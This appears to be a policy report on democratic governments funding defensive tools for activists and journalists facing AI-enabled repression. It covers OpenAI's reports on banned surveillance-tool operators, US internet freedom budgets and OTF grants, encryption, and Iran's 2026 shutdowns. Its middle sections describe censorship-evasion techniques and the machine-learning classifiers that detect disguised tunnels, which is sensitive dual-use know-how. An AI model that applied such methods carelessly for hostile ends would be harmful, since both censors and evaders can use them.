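# Public Funding of Defensive AI Tools for Activists and Journalists Facing AI-Enabled Repression

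## What is AI-enabled repression, and what counts as a defensive tool?

AI-enabled repression is a state's use of artificial intelligence to monitor, censor, identify, impersonate or intimidate its critics, at home or abroad. Its usual targets are activists, journalists and human rights defenders. The term "people at risk" covers them and anyone else a state may pursue for what they say or do. A defensive tool is software or a service that protects these people. Some defensive tools use AI, but several of the best known do not. Democratic governments have funded such tools for years through what they call internet freedom programmes, and the spread of AI has reopened the question of what they should fund.

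Secret police opened letters and followed people home long before AI, which mostly makes such surveillance cheaper. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, argue that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but extends their reach, lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. They also treat authoritarianism as a set of practices, separate from whether a country counts as an autocracy. This distinction matters for public funding because some of the governments that might fund defensive tools engage in the same practices.

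### Five uses of AI against critics

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) gives the fullest account of bulk monitoring. It describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese business hours, and wanted help with the sales pitch and code for a tool they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitch, the tool collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

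OpenAI could see little beyond what these people typed. It found no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. The code mostly called Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. OpenAI could not tell whether anybody had used the tool, and the operators may have exaggerated in their sales pitches. This is therefore good evidence that someone was building such a system, but fairly thin evidence that a Chinese agency ran one. Banning the accounts took away the operators' help with editing and debugging, but OpenAI could not stop them from using Llama to run the tool.

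OpenAI's follow-up, *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), has much the same limits. One user, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built it, and called its cases a limited snapshot of use by individuals. The company also has an interest in how the cases are presented, since it introduced them with an appeal for "democratic AI" that referred to its own submission on US AI policy.

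*Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is a European Court of Human Rights judgment involving facial recognition. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prison over peaceful protests. Police found photographs and a video of the ride on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them gave Glukhin's name, but police identified him in less than two days and arrested him at an underground station a week after the ride. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros) for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court held that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression.

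The judges at the European Court of Human Rights inferred that software had done the matching. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, the police report omitted the method, and the government did not respond when the court asked directly. The judges relied on the speed of the identification, the lack of any other explanation, and the government's own citation of a decree on cameras in the underground. Although this is the best-tested of the cases described here, the court never saw an official log of a face search. Anyone trying to count how often this happens will face the same lack of records.

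Automated censorship is easier to study in a chatbot, because outsiders can repeat the tests. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the visible reasoning of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with its final answers to political prompts. DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but its answers tended to omit material that appeared in its reasoning, most noticeably when a prompt concerned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilise people. An earlier test of smaller models derived from DeepSeek had found much more censorship on similar topics, so the rate depends a good deal on the version.

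Chinese rules from 2017 and 2020 require developers to filter content and penalise companies that fail to do so. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists across languages and carries over into models trained on its output, which suggests that the censorship lies partly in the model itself and not only in a filter on the company's servers. An activist who downloads such a model to keep questions private may therefore still get censored answers. The filtering of ordinary posts is harder to inspect. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) gives a second-hand account of Russia's Oculus project, which reportedly detects restricted text automatically and monitors the people who share it.

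The gap between public alarm and hard evidence of state action is widest for synthetic media. *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)*, from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), identifies at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. That count alone does not show how many of the fakes came from governments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case with a state link, in which a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement suggested that colleagues had attached AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence when they filed false complaints to get critics' accounts removed. The case rests on one person's description of the work.

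Journalists also need a way to show that a recording is genuine when officials dismiss it as AI-generated, which is a different task from detecting fakes. In May 2026, authorities in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí detained two online journalists under a new law against AI impersonation and disinformation. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) links the arrests to the journalists' reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said that AI had generated the video.

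Transnational repression, the pursuit of exiles, combines several of these methods. The same law enforcement user had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in a single province, thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and more than 100 tactics against dissidents and other critics. OpenAI matched some of these claims to publicly available online material. For example, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI did not match other claims, including that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident and had forged papers from a US county court to get a platform to remove content.

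The harassment is well supported by evidence, but AI's part in it is less clear. OpenAI could not confirm the user's claim that teams had experimented with downloadable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and the posts it traced did not seem to come from its own models. Reach was often poor, and of more than 50,000 posts that one unit recorded on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. Yet the user also reported that some targets had cut back their activity or given up, and a message that nobody else sees can still frighten a person into silence. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) could not find real examples for every use of AI they discuss in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, so they fill some gaps with hypothetical ones.

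### What the global figures measure

The usual source for global trends in internet freedom is Freedom on the Net, an annual index by the US nonprofit Freedom House that scores countries out of 100 on 21 questions. For the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson reports a 16th consecutive year of global decline. Conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries between June 2025 and May 2026 and improved in 8. Iran fell furthest, after a blackout of about 88 days, and joined China and Myanmar at the bottom. Bangladesh improved most. Only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that the index rates "free" (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*).

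Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries this year, and its previous edition had found declines in 27 of 72, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*. The shares of countries with declines, 42% in 2026 and 38% in the previous edition, are not comparable because Freedom House chose the 38 countries it still covers to represent a range of regions and regimes. Hendrix and Jahangir attribute the reduced research to the loss of US government money, which had paid for much of the index for years. Freedom House now relies on summaries by its own staff, with outside experts for only some countries. It also has a stake in the subject, since it calls for more investment in anticensorship technology and has received part of its own funding from internet freedom grants.

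The other caution, which matters more for an argument about AI, is that the figures support the claim that online repression is getting worse but do not show how much of the worsening is due to AI. The index covers shutdowns, blocked sites, arrests for posts and much else, and the worst events of the year needed no machine learning. Ordering telephone companies to cut the connection, for example, is a very old technique.

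The problem also occurs in democracies. The United States scored 73, four points above the "partly free" band, and Vesteinsson describes extensive federal surveillance of online activists who had mobilised over the presence of immigration agents in Minnesota, as well as prosecutions of online journalists who covered the protests. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in the United Kingdom and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system. They found weak human oversight, gaps in regulation and the reuse of administrative data for policing in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected the features that enable abuse to differ sharply between regimes. Six systems, chosen partly because enough public documentation existed in English, cannot show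 how common this is, but they are enough to show that governments don't divide neatly into those that repress and those that protect.

### Matching tools to threats

No single program protects against all of these threats, and for some there is no program at all. The table lists each threat, the main kind of tool used against it, and what that tool does not protect.

| Threat | Defensive tool | Does the tool use AI? | What stays exposed |
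|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of messages and browsing | Encrypted messengers such as Signal; Tor, which relays traffic through several computers | No | Public posts; anything on a seized phone |
| Monitoring of questions put to a chatbot | Private AI assistants | Yes | The device itself |
| Facial recognition | Software that blurs or alters faces in images | Often | Faces in front of street cameras |
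| Automated censorship | Circumvention tools, such as VPNs, that reach blocked sites | Mostly no | Everyone, in a full shutdown |
| Synthetic media | Deepfake detectors | Yes | People who have already believed the fake |
| False claims that real footage is fake | Provenance records: signed data on a file's origin and edits | No | Footage without such a record |
| Spyware, often against exiles | Checks for known traces, such as Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit | No | New spyware; threats to relatives |

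The tool in the "Peer Review" case, in the first row, was meant to read public posts, which encryption does not protect. Signal helps only if organisers move their planning into private messages, where it reaches fewer people. The case for private assistants follows quite directly from OpenAI's reports. The company could describe the operators' plans because it could read their prompts. A journalist who asks an ordinary hosted chatbot to summarise leaked documents gives the same access to the provider and to any government able to compel it.

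Four of the seven rows involve little or no AI on the defender's side. Signal encrypts messages with keys that only the sender and recipient hold, and the encryption works the same way whether a person or a language model is trying to read them. A rule-based spyware check compares data from a phone with a list of known traces. Sometimes the threat is not AI either. Harrison and Wisniak note that AI is not currently a fundamental component of Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware.

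Advocates often describe tools and threats as AI when they are not. In the *Journal of Democracy* essay *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, Cevallos (2025) states that apps like Signal "use AI to ensure secure communication" and gives the Mobile Verification Toolkit as an example of AI that detects spyware. Both descriptions are wrong. The essay is also imprecise about threats, counting Belarus's state-sponsored trolls, active since at least 2011, as AI-powered harassment. Cevallos asks governments and donors for grants to develop AI tools for human rights work, including tools for evading surveillance.

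If a legislature took that request literally, it would create a budget line for "AI tools" that excluded the essay's own two examples of digital protection, unless their developers added an AI feature to qualify. An encrypted messenger needs money for servers, security audits and steady maintenance. Developers train a deepfake detector on existing fakes and must keep collecting new ones as the generators change, so its funder is paying for a research programme with no natural end. Success must also be judged differently, because a detector returns a likelihood that someone has to interpret under pressure. If one fund treats both kinds of tool alike, its managers could cite Signal's reputation to support a detector that hasn't established its own.

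Cevallos argues more convincingly that activists often wait a year or more after a technology becomes widely available for the resources to counter its misuse. The essay also cites a survey by CANVAS, a group that trains nonviolent movements, in which 97.1% of respondents wanted to learn more about using AI in their work. But the respondents were activists and partners of the group, whose AI programme Cevallos helps to lead, and wanting to learn about AI does not show that it protects them. Much of what they might learn, such as tailoring messages to an audience, is campaigning rather than defence. Communication tools can also be defensive, though. After Venezuela's 2024 election, media organisations used AI-generated newscasters to present the news so that real reporters could stay out of sight.

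### The policy question

The question is whether democratic governments should fund open-source defensive tools for people at risk, many of whom live in other countries. Democracies could also oppose AI-enabled repression through export controls, sanctions or asylum, but those measures are outside this question. Tools without AI also count as defensive if they protect people from the practices described above.

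Public funding of defensive AI tools raises several difficulties. Politicians control the money, and they may change their minds or have activists in their own country under surveillance. Anyone can read, reuse and change open-source code, so a funder cannot restrict it to the people it was meant for. Most of the intended users cannot vote in the country that sets the budget, and they often have no safe way to report whether the tools worked.

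## Which governments have paid for such tools, and how does the money reach them?

The United States has spent more on internet freedom than any other country, according to Epifanova's (2025) memo for the German Council on Foreign Relations, *Trump's Reshuffling of US Foreign Aid Endangers Internet Freedom*. Its spending is fairly easy to trace because Congress sets a minimum for internet freedom in its appropriations laws. The policy began in 2008, as Brookings' *Internet Freedom* recounts, when the religious-liberty advocate Michael Horowitz suggested to Representative Frank Wolf that Congress set money aside for Falun Gong, which Beijing calls a dangerous cult. The money was meant to help its members distribute software that got past China's national firewall.

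### How the US budget grew

Since then, the State Department and the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM) have held most of the money. USAGM, formerly the Broadcasting Board of Governors, oversees Voice of America and other international broadcasters. It pays the Open Technology Fund (OTF), a nonprofit in Washington that supports open-source tools. OTF started in 2012 as a programme inside Radio Free Asia, one of the broadcasters USAGM oversees, and became independent in 2019.

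The broadcasting agency's internet freedom funding was $1.6 million a year until 2011, when Congress added $10 million, according to the Open Technology Fund's account of its first budgets. The table gives later amounts by US fiscal year (October to September), not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Broadcasting agency | State Department and USAID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9.1m | about $25m | $34.1m |
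| 2014 | $25.5m | $25m | $50.5m |
| 2017 | $15m | $35.5m | $50.5m |
| 2024 and 2025, each | $43.5m | not stated in OTF's filing | not stated in OTF's filing |
| 2026 | $40.5m | about $37.9m, if the rest goes there | at least $78.4m |

The 2017 figures come from the Open Technology Fund's (OTF) summary of that year's law. The total had not changed since 2014, but Congress had moved about $10 million from the broadcasters to the State Department. OTF's own budget then grew from about $10 million in 2019 to $40 million in 2023, according to *Trump Cuts Funding to FOSS Projects*, an article on The Libre News, a small technology site. For 2024 and 2025, OTF's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) cites an appropriation of $43.5 million in each year. OTF filed the complaint after the Trump administration tried to end its grant, and in October 2025 it told the court that USAGM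 was still withholding $25.1 million of the 2025 money. An appropriation is therefore the most that could have reached the tools in that year, and the actual amount may have been much lower.

For 2026, the House-passed text published by the U.S. Congress sets a minimum of $78,375,000 for internet freedom worldwide. The whole spending package was enacted on 3 February 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service report (2025, since updated). The law's explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*, allots the Open Technology Fund (OTF) $40.5 million of the U.S. Agency for Global Media's (USAGM) $643 million. Earlier laws counted USAGM's internet freedom funding towards the overall minimum. If this law counts OTF's allotment in the same way, about $37.9 million remains for the State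 Department.

Epifanova gives a figure of around $270 million for State Department and USAID programmes, more than three times the 2026 minimum. It covers "these and similar" programmes, so it probably includes broader digital work, such as cybersecurity aid, and exceeds the budget for defensive tools alone.

For 2026, the president requested only $153 million for USAGM, to pay for an orderly shutdown, but Congress did not agree. For 2027, the administration wants to move the agency's work into a $238 million State Department account, with no duty to keep funding any particular grantee at past levels. In *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Hogg (2026) supports the reorganisation but asks Congress to guarantee OTF at least $60 million.

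### Three channels

The State Department's main channel is its Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor (DRL). Epifanova describes DRL grants in every region of the world for secure technology, digital security training, research on threats and work against repressive internet laws. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, paid for digital rights and cybersecurity projects in individual countries until the administration dismantled it in 2025 and moved its surviving programmes to the State Department. The public record of both channels may be incomplete. In a 2022 law reproduced by FindLaw, Congress ordered the two agencies to report the full scope of their internet freedom programmes but let them put part of the report in a classified annex.

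The third channel runs from Congress through USAGM to OTF, and its original purpose was narrower. In the 2014 law, Congress gave the broadcasting agency money for tools that would let people reach the broadcasters' own blocked websites, which helps explain why so much of OTF's work still involves circumvention tools. Congress also told all the agencies to favour countries that restrict online expression and are "important to the national interests of the United States", so activists in countries of little interest to Washington had lower priority, however harsh their governments were.

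Congress widened the Open Technology Fund's mandate in a 2021 defence law. The mandate now covers technology for getting around censorship, secure communication tools, and "other forms of privacy and security technology". Spyware checks, private AI assistants and software that blurs faces could plausibly qualify. Deepfake forensics fits less easily, since detecting a deepfake doesn't help anyone reach a blocked site or keep information private.

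OTF receives its appropriation in instalments, called drawdowns, which it requests from USAGM. In early 2025 USAGM usually paid within a week. OTF requested $655,508 in operating funds for March 2025. At that rate, its operating costs would be about $7.9 million a year, or 18% of its appropriation. The State Department can also add money by sending it to USAGM, which then amends OTF's grant. According to the complaint, the congressional appropriation covers about 98% of OTF's budget, so a decision within USAGM can stop nearly all of OTF's funding.

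### One grant from appropriation to audit

*Information Controls Research Program 2026* (2026), by the Canadian research group the Citizen Lab, describes OTF's 2026 research call. The programme pays people to study how authoritarian governments restrict information and how to counter them. The Citizen Lab is one of the organisations that host these researchers.

1. Congress appropriates the money and USAGM passes it to OTF under an annual grant.
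2. OTF opens a public call. This one ran from 27 July to 7 September 2026, and applicants had to submit a concept note, a first outline of the project.
3. OTF's staff review the notes and invite some applicants to write a full proposal together with a host organisation. An independent advisory council then makes the final review of the competitive ones.
4. OTF signs a contract directly with the researcher. The stipend is $7,000 a month for three, six, nine or twelve months, with up to $5,000 each for travel and equipment.
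5. The researcher has to meet agreed objectives to get paid and reports every month, while the host sends OTF a separate "traffic light" rating of progress.

The largest possible award is therefore $94,000. OTF bars anyone who develops or sells surveillance technology and anyone under US or international sanctions. The earliest start date is 1 March 2027, almost six months after the deadline and about thirteen months after Congress passed the 2026 appropriation. OTF's money generally does not expire at the end of the year, so an award may draw on an older budget. Still, someone who noticed a new form of censorship in October 2026 would have missed the call and had to wait for the next one, roughly the delay of a year or more that Cevallos complained about.

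OTF also requires a security audit of every technology it supports, in which specialists search the code for weaknesses that an attacker could use. It told the court that it had paid for more than 200 audits and issued over 2,500 security patches. Hogg notes that federal auditors can also examine OTF's own accounts. These audits can show whether a tool is safe to run and whether the money went where it should, but not whether the tool protected anyone.

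### What OTF's funds pay for

USAGM's *Open Technology Fund* (2024) describes support for tools at every stage, from proof of concept to efforts lasting several years. The Internet Freedom Fund is the main source of money for new tools and improvements to existing ones. The Rapid Response Fund pays for emergency help when a state attacks a newsroom or an activist group online, and had supported over 400 interventions by March 2025.

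OTF has a separate fund for maintenance, the Free and Open Source Software (FOSS) Sustainability Fund, which pays for the upkeep of shared components that many privacy tools depend on. Donors easily overlook this work, although a flaw in one shared library can expose the users of every tool built on it. The Libre News reports that OTF's awards across its funds have included $800,000 for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites need to encrypt their traffic, and about $400,000 for F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps.

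OTF set up the Surge and Sustain Fund with the State Department in December 2021. Unlike the others, it pays the running costs of circumvention tools that already work. Each extra VPN user takes up server capacity and bandwidth, and many users in China or Iran cannot pay for it. Without a subsidy, the operator has to slow the service or limit the number of users, often just when a government has blocked more sites. OTF's call for applications, as reposted by Triple Funds, excludes development work. The fund covers only the additional cost of users the operator can show it served each month in listed countries. Its grantees include Psiphon, Lantern and nthLink.

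The Open Technology Fund's *OTF increases funding for circumvention tools to support 46 million monthly users* reports that use of the circumvention tools OTF supports grew from 9 million monthly users in 2021 to 40 million, at about $0.07 per user per month. The State Department provided $17.7 million to help establish the fund.

At $0.07 a month each, the more than 45 million users cited in the complaint would cost about $38 million a year. Together with OTF's operating expenses, that would exceed its entire 2025 appropriation before it spent anything on new tools. OTF cannot have been paying that much from the appropriation alone, so presumably the subsidy covers only some of those users, the average cost has fallen, or State Department money fills part of the gap. When a government blocks more of the internet, demand for existing VPNs rises, and the money to meet it competes with funding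 for anything new, including work on AI.

### How much of the money concerns AI?

The appropriations documents give no total for AI. The 2026 explanatory statement has a single line for OTF and no breakdown of the $78.4 million. Congress did specify AI funding elsewhere in the same statement, giving $13 million to an AI Safety and Security Initiative in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, but that is not an internet freedom programme.

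A few projects can be identified, but their costs cannot. Hogg, citing USAGM's 2024 financial report, lists projects that used generative AI to detect and get around censorship. The list also includes Geneva, which automates the search for ways past a censor using a genetic algorithm, an older form of automated trial and error. Whether Geneva counts as an AI tool depends on how broadly one defines AI.

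OTF's plans for 2025 give a rough upper limit on its AI-related funding. In a November 2025 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recorded that OTF was ready to sign 61 contracts worth $15 million in total. They were for VPN support, new circumvention techniques, work against "AI-enhanced censorship", decentralised messaging and ways to communicate during shutdowns. The AI work was one of five purposes and had no separate sum attached, so its planned share was well under $15 million. The Open Technology Fund's *Plaintiff's Motion for Further Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2025) reports over 1,030 applications since March of that year, none of which OTF had been able to fund.

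The 2026 research call adds little to the count. Its theme could include a study of AI censorship, but the call reserves no money for one. The Citizen Lab, as a host, lists AI as one of eight research topics and describes it as work on bias, transparency and accountability. Its examples are studies of algorithmic policing and automated immigration decisions in Canada, and of an AI-enabled influence operation aimed at overthrowing Iran's government. These investigations are useful, but none is a tool that a journalist could install on a phone.

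The total is much larger if it includes tools such as Signal and Tor, which protect people from AI-enabled monitoring without using AI. By that count, most of OTF's budget already goes to defence against AI-enabled repression. Only a handful of projects contain AI or were built to counter it, and there is no published figure for their cost. None of the 61 contracts lists facial recognition or deepfakes among its purposes. A legislature that wanted to fund defences against them would be starting something mostly new, and could not simply cite OTF's record as proof that it works.

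### Other democracies

Direct support from other governments is harder to add up. OTF called its fund for running costs the Multilateral Surge and Sustain Fund, but every financial backer it thanked in its announcement was a US agency. Epifanova suggests building on two German programmes, the Prototype Fund and the Sovereign Tech Fund, but gives no amounts. She presents them as a basis for open-source funding in general, so they do not show how much Germany spends on people at risk.

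The other available figures are small or count projects instead of money. The NGI Zero Commons Fund, part of the EU's Next Generation Internet initiative, chose 47 open-source projects in its latest round (APC, *47 Open source projects receive NLnet grants to boost digital autonomy*, 2026). The Common Good Cyber Fund, run by the Internet Society Foundation, awarded $3.85 million to 14 nonprofits over two years (Afonso, *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*, 2026). That is about $1.9 million a year, roughly a twentieth of OTF's 2026 appropriation. Epifanova concludes that no European country could replace the American money on its own, and proposes a joint European foundation modelled on OTF.

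## Can tools keep messages, browsing and AI use private from a state?

End-to-end encryption hides what a message contains. Each phone creates a private key that never leaves it and a matching public key that it shares. The sender's app uses the recipient's public key to set up a secret that scrambles the message, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company running the service cannot read the data it passes along, so it could not give the state the text even under a court order. Signal encrypts every conversation this way. *AI for Individual Rights*, a toolkit from the Human Rights Foundation, a US nonprofit that supports dissidents, recommends Signal for messages and calls.

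Metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, is much harder to hide than the content of messages. A messaging service has to know where to deliver each message. A state-controlled phone company can see that a phone contacted the service, at what time, and roughly how much data it sent. Suppose a ministry document leaks one night, and one official's phone and one reporter's phone kept sending and receiving data within seconds of each other that evening. Investigators then have a suspect without reading any messages. Anyone who can unlock a seized phone can also read the messages still stored on it. Spyware also gets around encryption, by reading what is on the phone while its owner uses it.

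Browsing leaks metadata too. Most websites encrypt their pages, but the browser usually sends the site's name unencrypted when it connects. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) recorded traffic at a regional US internet provider and found a site name in 99.8% of connections that used the latest version of TLS, the web's standard encryption. Iran's filters read that name and break the connection if the site is banned, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). A VPN hides the name by encrypting all traffic between the user and a server abroad, but the VPN's operator can then see where the user goes. Tor sends traffic through several relays so that no single relay has both the user's address and the destination. The local network's operator can often still detect the use of either tool, and a censor can then block it.

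### How censors recognise a disguised connection

China's firewall has long searched the readable parts of internet traffic for banned words and names. It inspects copies of packets, the small units in which data travels, and when it finds a match, it sends forged packets that make the two computers close their connection. To do this, the firewall has to track each connection, and a user can disrupt that tracking. One way is to send a false closing packet that expires after passing the firewall's monitor but before reaching the website. The monitor then stops tracking the connection, which stays open because the website never receives the packet.

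Researchers had to find such tricks by hand until *Geneva* (Bock, Hughey and colleagues, 2019) automated the search. The program builds random strategies from four operations: dropping a packet, copying it, splitting it or altering its header. It tries each strategy against a real censor and scores the result, with a penalty for damaging the connection. It then keeps the best strategies, changes and combines them at random, and repeats this over many generations.

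Geneva reproduced 30 of 36 strategies that earlier researchers had published. The other six needed operations that the team had left out, such as pausing between packets. In 27 experiments against China's firewall, it produced working strategies of four broad types, some of them new. But a strategy that worked in one country could fail in another. According to a summary of the results by Lantern, which makes its own circumvention tool, one type worked in 80–96% of attempts in China and never in Kazakhstan. Geneva needed four to eight hours to find what worked against each censor. This speed was its main advantage, since several published tricks had already stopped working by 2019. Geneva leaves the destination visible, so it does not help when a censor blocks a site's address.

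To reach a blocked address, a user must tunnel through another server. The most popular tunnels now imitate ordinary encrypted browsing, so a censor who inspects their bytes finds little unusual. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *obfsgen* that censors therefore now look at the size, direction and timing of packets. When someone opens a secure website through a tunnel, the handshake that sets up the site's encryption travels inside the tunnel's own encrypted connection and produces a recognisable run of packet sizes. The detour through the tunnel's server also adds a delay.

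Machine learning is well suited to detecting this kind of pattern. The censor uses labelled examples to train software to tell tunnel traffic from ordinary traffic. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes one method that learns the typical sequence of packet lengths for each VPN protocol. The censor can then contact a suspected server to see whether it responds like a VPN.

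There is good evidence that governments have bought equipment of this general kind. Hussain and colleagues note that leaked code from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose customers include Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, uses packet sizes and directions to identify circumvention tools. China's firewall began blocking tunnels disguised as web traffic in 2022. Neither fact shows that any state runs classifiers as strong as those researchers build for their tests.

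False alarms limit what a censor can do. Suppose a hypothetical network has a million connections, and 10,000 of them are tunnels created by circumvention tools. A detector that catches 85% of the tunnels and wrongly flags 1% of other connections would block 8,500 tunnels and 9,900 innocent connections. A government might accept that. But if a better disguise cuts detection to 3%, the same detector would block only 300 tunnels and still block 9,900 innocent connections, angering many businesses while censoring very little.

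Older tools such as obfs4 tried to disguise tunnel traffic by adding random padding and delays. But random-looking traffic was itself conspicuous, and these additions could only enlarge packets and lengthen delays that were already too large and too long to pass as normal traffic. Two designs from November 2026 instead use generative models to copy real traffic. CenShaper gives each tunnel server the traffic pattern of a different real website, and the user's device and the server compute the same packet schedule from a secret they already share. Obfsgen uses a small model trained on about 23 million connections from a university network to generate new, normal-looking schedules. If there is no data to send when a packet is due, it sends padding.

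The table shows how many disguised connections the researchers' own classifiers caught. The two teams used different traffic and thresholds, so the figures can't be used to rank the tools.

| Tool and test by | What the censor's software learned from | False alarms | Caught without the tool | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenShaper, Hussain and colleagues | Undisguised tunnels and ordinary traffic | 1% | over 85% | about 3% |
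| CenShaper, same team | Disguises that copy other websites | 1% | not applicable | 8.2% |
| CenShaper, same team | Every disguise in use | 1% | not applicable | 77% |
| Obfsgen, Wu and colleagues | Undisguised tunnels and ordinary traffic | 0.6% | 100% | under 2% |
| Obfsgen, same team | Ordinary traffic only | 0.6% | 18.4% | 1.7–3% |
| Obfsgen, same team | Output of the very model in use | 0.6% | not applicable | 5–8% |

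These are laboratory results, and a real censor may have better classifiers or watch traffic for longer. CenShaper shapes only the first 20 data packets of a connection, and its tests did not cover detection after that point. Obfsgen covers the whole connection but slows it down. With a typical long-distance delay, a single connection carried about a third of what the server had to send. Wu and colleagues also warn that a censor could look for patterns across all of a user's connections, which their tool does not hide.

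The 77% figure poses a problem for anyone funding open-source tools. Publishing the code does little harm, but CenShaper's operator has to keep secret which server copies which website. Obfsgen works best when outsiders do not have the trained model, but then they cannot test it. Public money could pay for code that anyone may inspect, but someone would still have to run the secret part and protect it for as long as people relied on it.

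### What Iran's 2026 blackout did to these tools

All of these methods disguise an internet connection, so they don't work without one. During Iran's June 2025 shutdown, the government filtered traffic at the border and let approved services through. International traffic fell by about 90%, according to Filterwatch (2025), a group that monitors Iran's internet. Some circumvention tools kept working. Psiphon, which switches between several connection methods, kept about 1.5 million users, a third of its usual number, according to Lantern's summary of a report by several organisations.

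In 2026 the government went much further and shut down the internet nationwide twice. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, measured the first shutdown from 8 to 25 January and the second from 1 March to 26 May, which they count as 86 days. The more common figure of 88 days counts from 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and the first cuts appeared.

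Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company. During the January 2026 shutdown, the company's equipment silently discarded the data but kept advertising Iranian addresses to the rest of the world, so monitors that track only those announcements showed little wrong. The number of Iranian computers visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 to between 10,000 and 11,000. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) reports that on 8 January the authorities also cut the domestic network, mobile phones and landlines. Aceto and colleagues conclude that no circumvention tool that relied on ordinary internet access could work during the shutdown.

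Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) reports more than 9.5 million users inside Iran on 30 January, and says that as the shutdown grew, half of Psiphon's traffic ran through connections volunteered by Iranians abroad. It calls that day the peak of the restrictions, but by Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's measurements, the first shutdown had ended five days earlier. The user count is impressive evidence of what such a tool can do once a damaged and heavily filtered connection returns, which is also when OTF's subsidies for running costs are most useful. It doesn't show whether the tool worked on the days with no connection at all. Normal use did not resume when the second shutdown ended, either. In June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) found that the VPNs many Iranians had relied on no longer worked or cost too much.

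Satellite links avoid the state's cables. Aceto and colleagues report that civil rights groups have helped smuggle about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022, or one for every 1,800 of the country's 90 million people. Iran responded with jamming, which floods the terminals' radio frequencies with noise. Euronews (2026) reports that users in parts of Tehran lost up to 40% of their packets. Other estimates range from 30% to 80%, though some areas were barely affected. Short messages can still arrive eventually because devices resend lost packets, but video calls and web browsing become practically impossible (Filterwatch, 2026). A reporter could therefore file a few paragraphs but probably not footage.

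Prison may be the larger deterrent. Owning a terminal can bring a sentence of six months to two years, and importing more than ten devices can bring up to ten years. Prinsloo and Newman (2026) report in *Iran's Crackdown on Starlink Sellers Hits Rare Link to Internet* that police arrested 46 people and seized 139 devices during the second blackout. A dish is also hard to hide from neighbours.

Iranian officials have given different accounts of how well the state can block Starlink. The government says it neutralised the service during the January protests, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). But on 30 September a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity, according to posts on X collected in Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse,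 September 2026* (2026). If he meant it, the number of terminals limits satellite access, and jamming is a partial measure that works only while terminals are scarce.

Ordinary phones that connect directly to satellites would remove the need for a dish. Aceto and colleagues found no reports that anyone in Iran used such a service in January. The Independent describes the technology as costly, with no clear source of funding. With either kind of satellite access, users would also depend on a private company's willingness to keep it switched on.

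Device-to-device apps work without a network provider. Phones pass messages to one another over Bluetooth, and a message can wait on one phone until another comes into range. This may be enough to spread word through a crowd, but a message leaves the country only if a phone along the way has another connection. Iranians reportedly used two such apps, Bitchat and a Persian version of it called Noghteha, whose code is not public. People downloaded Noghteha more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January, but it is hard to know how many of those downloads were made in Iran before the connection failed on the evening of the 8th.

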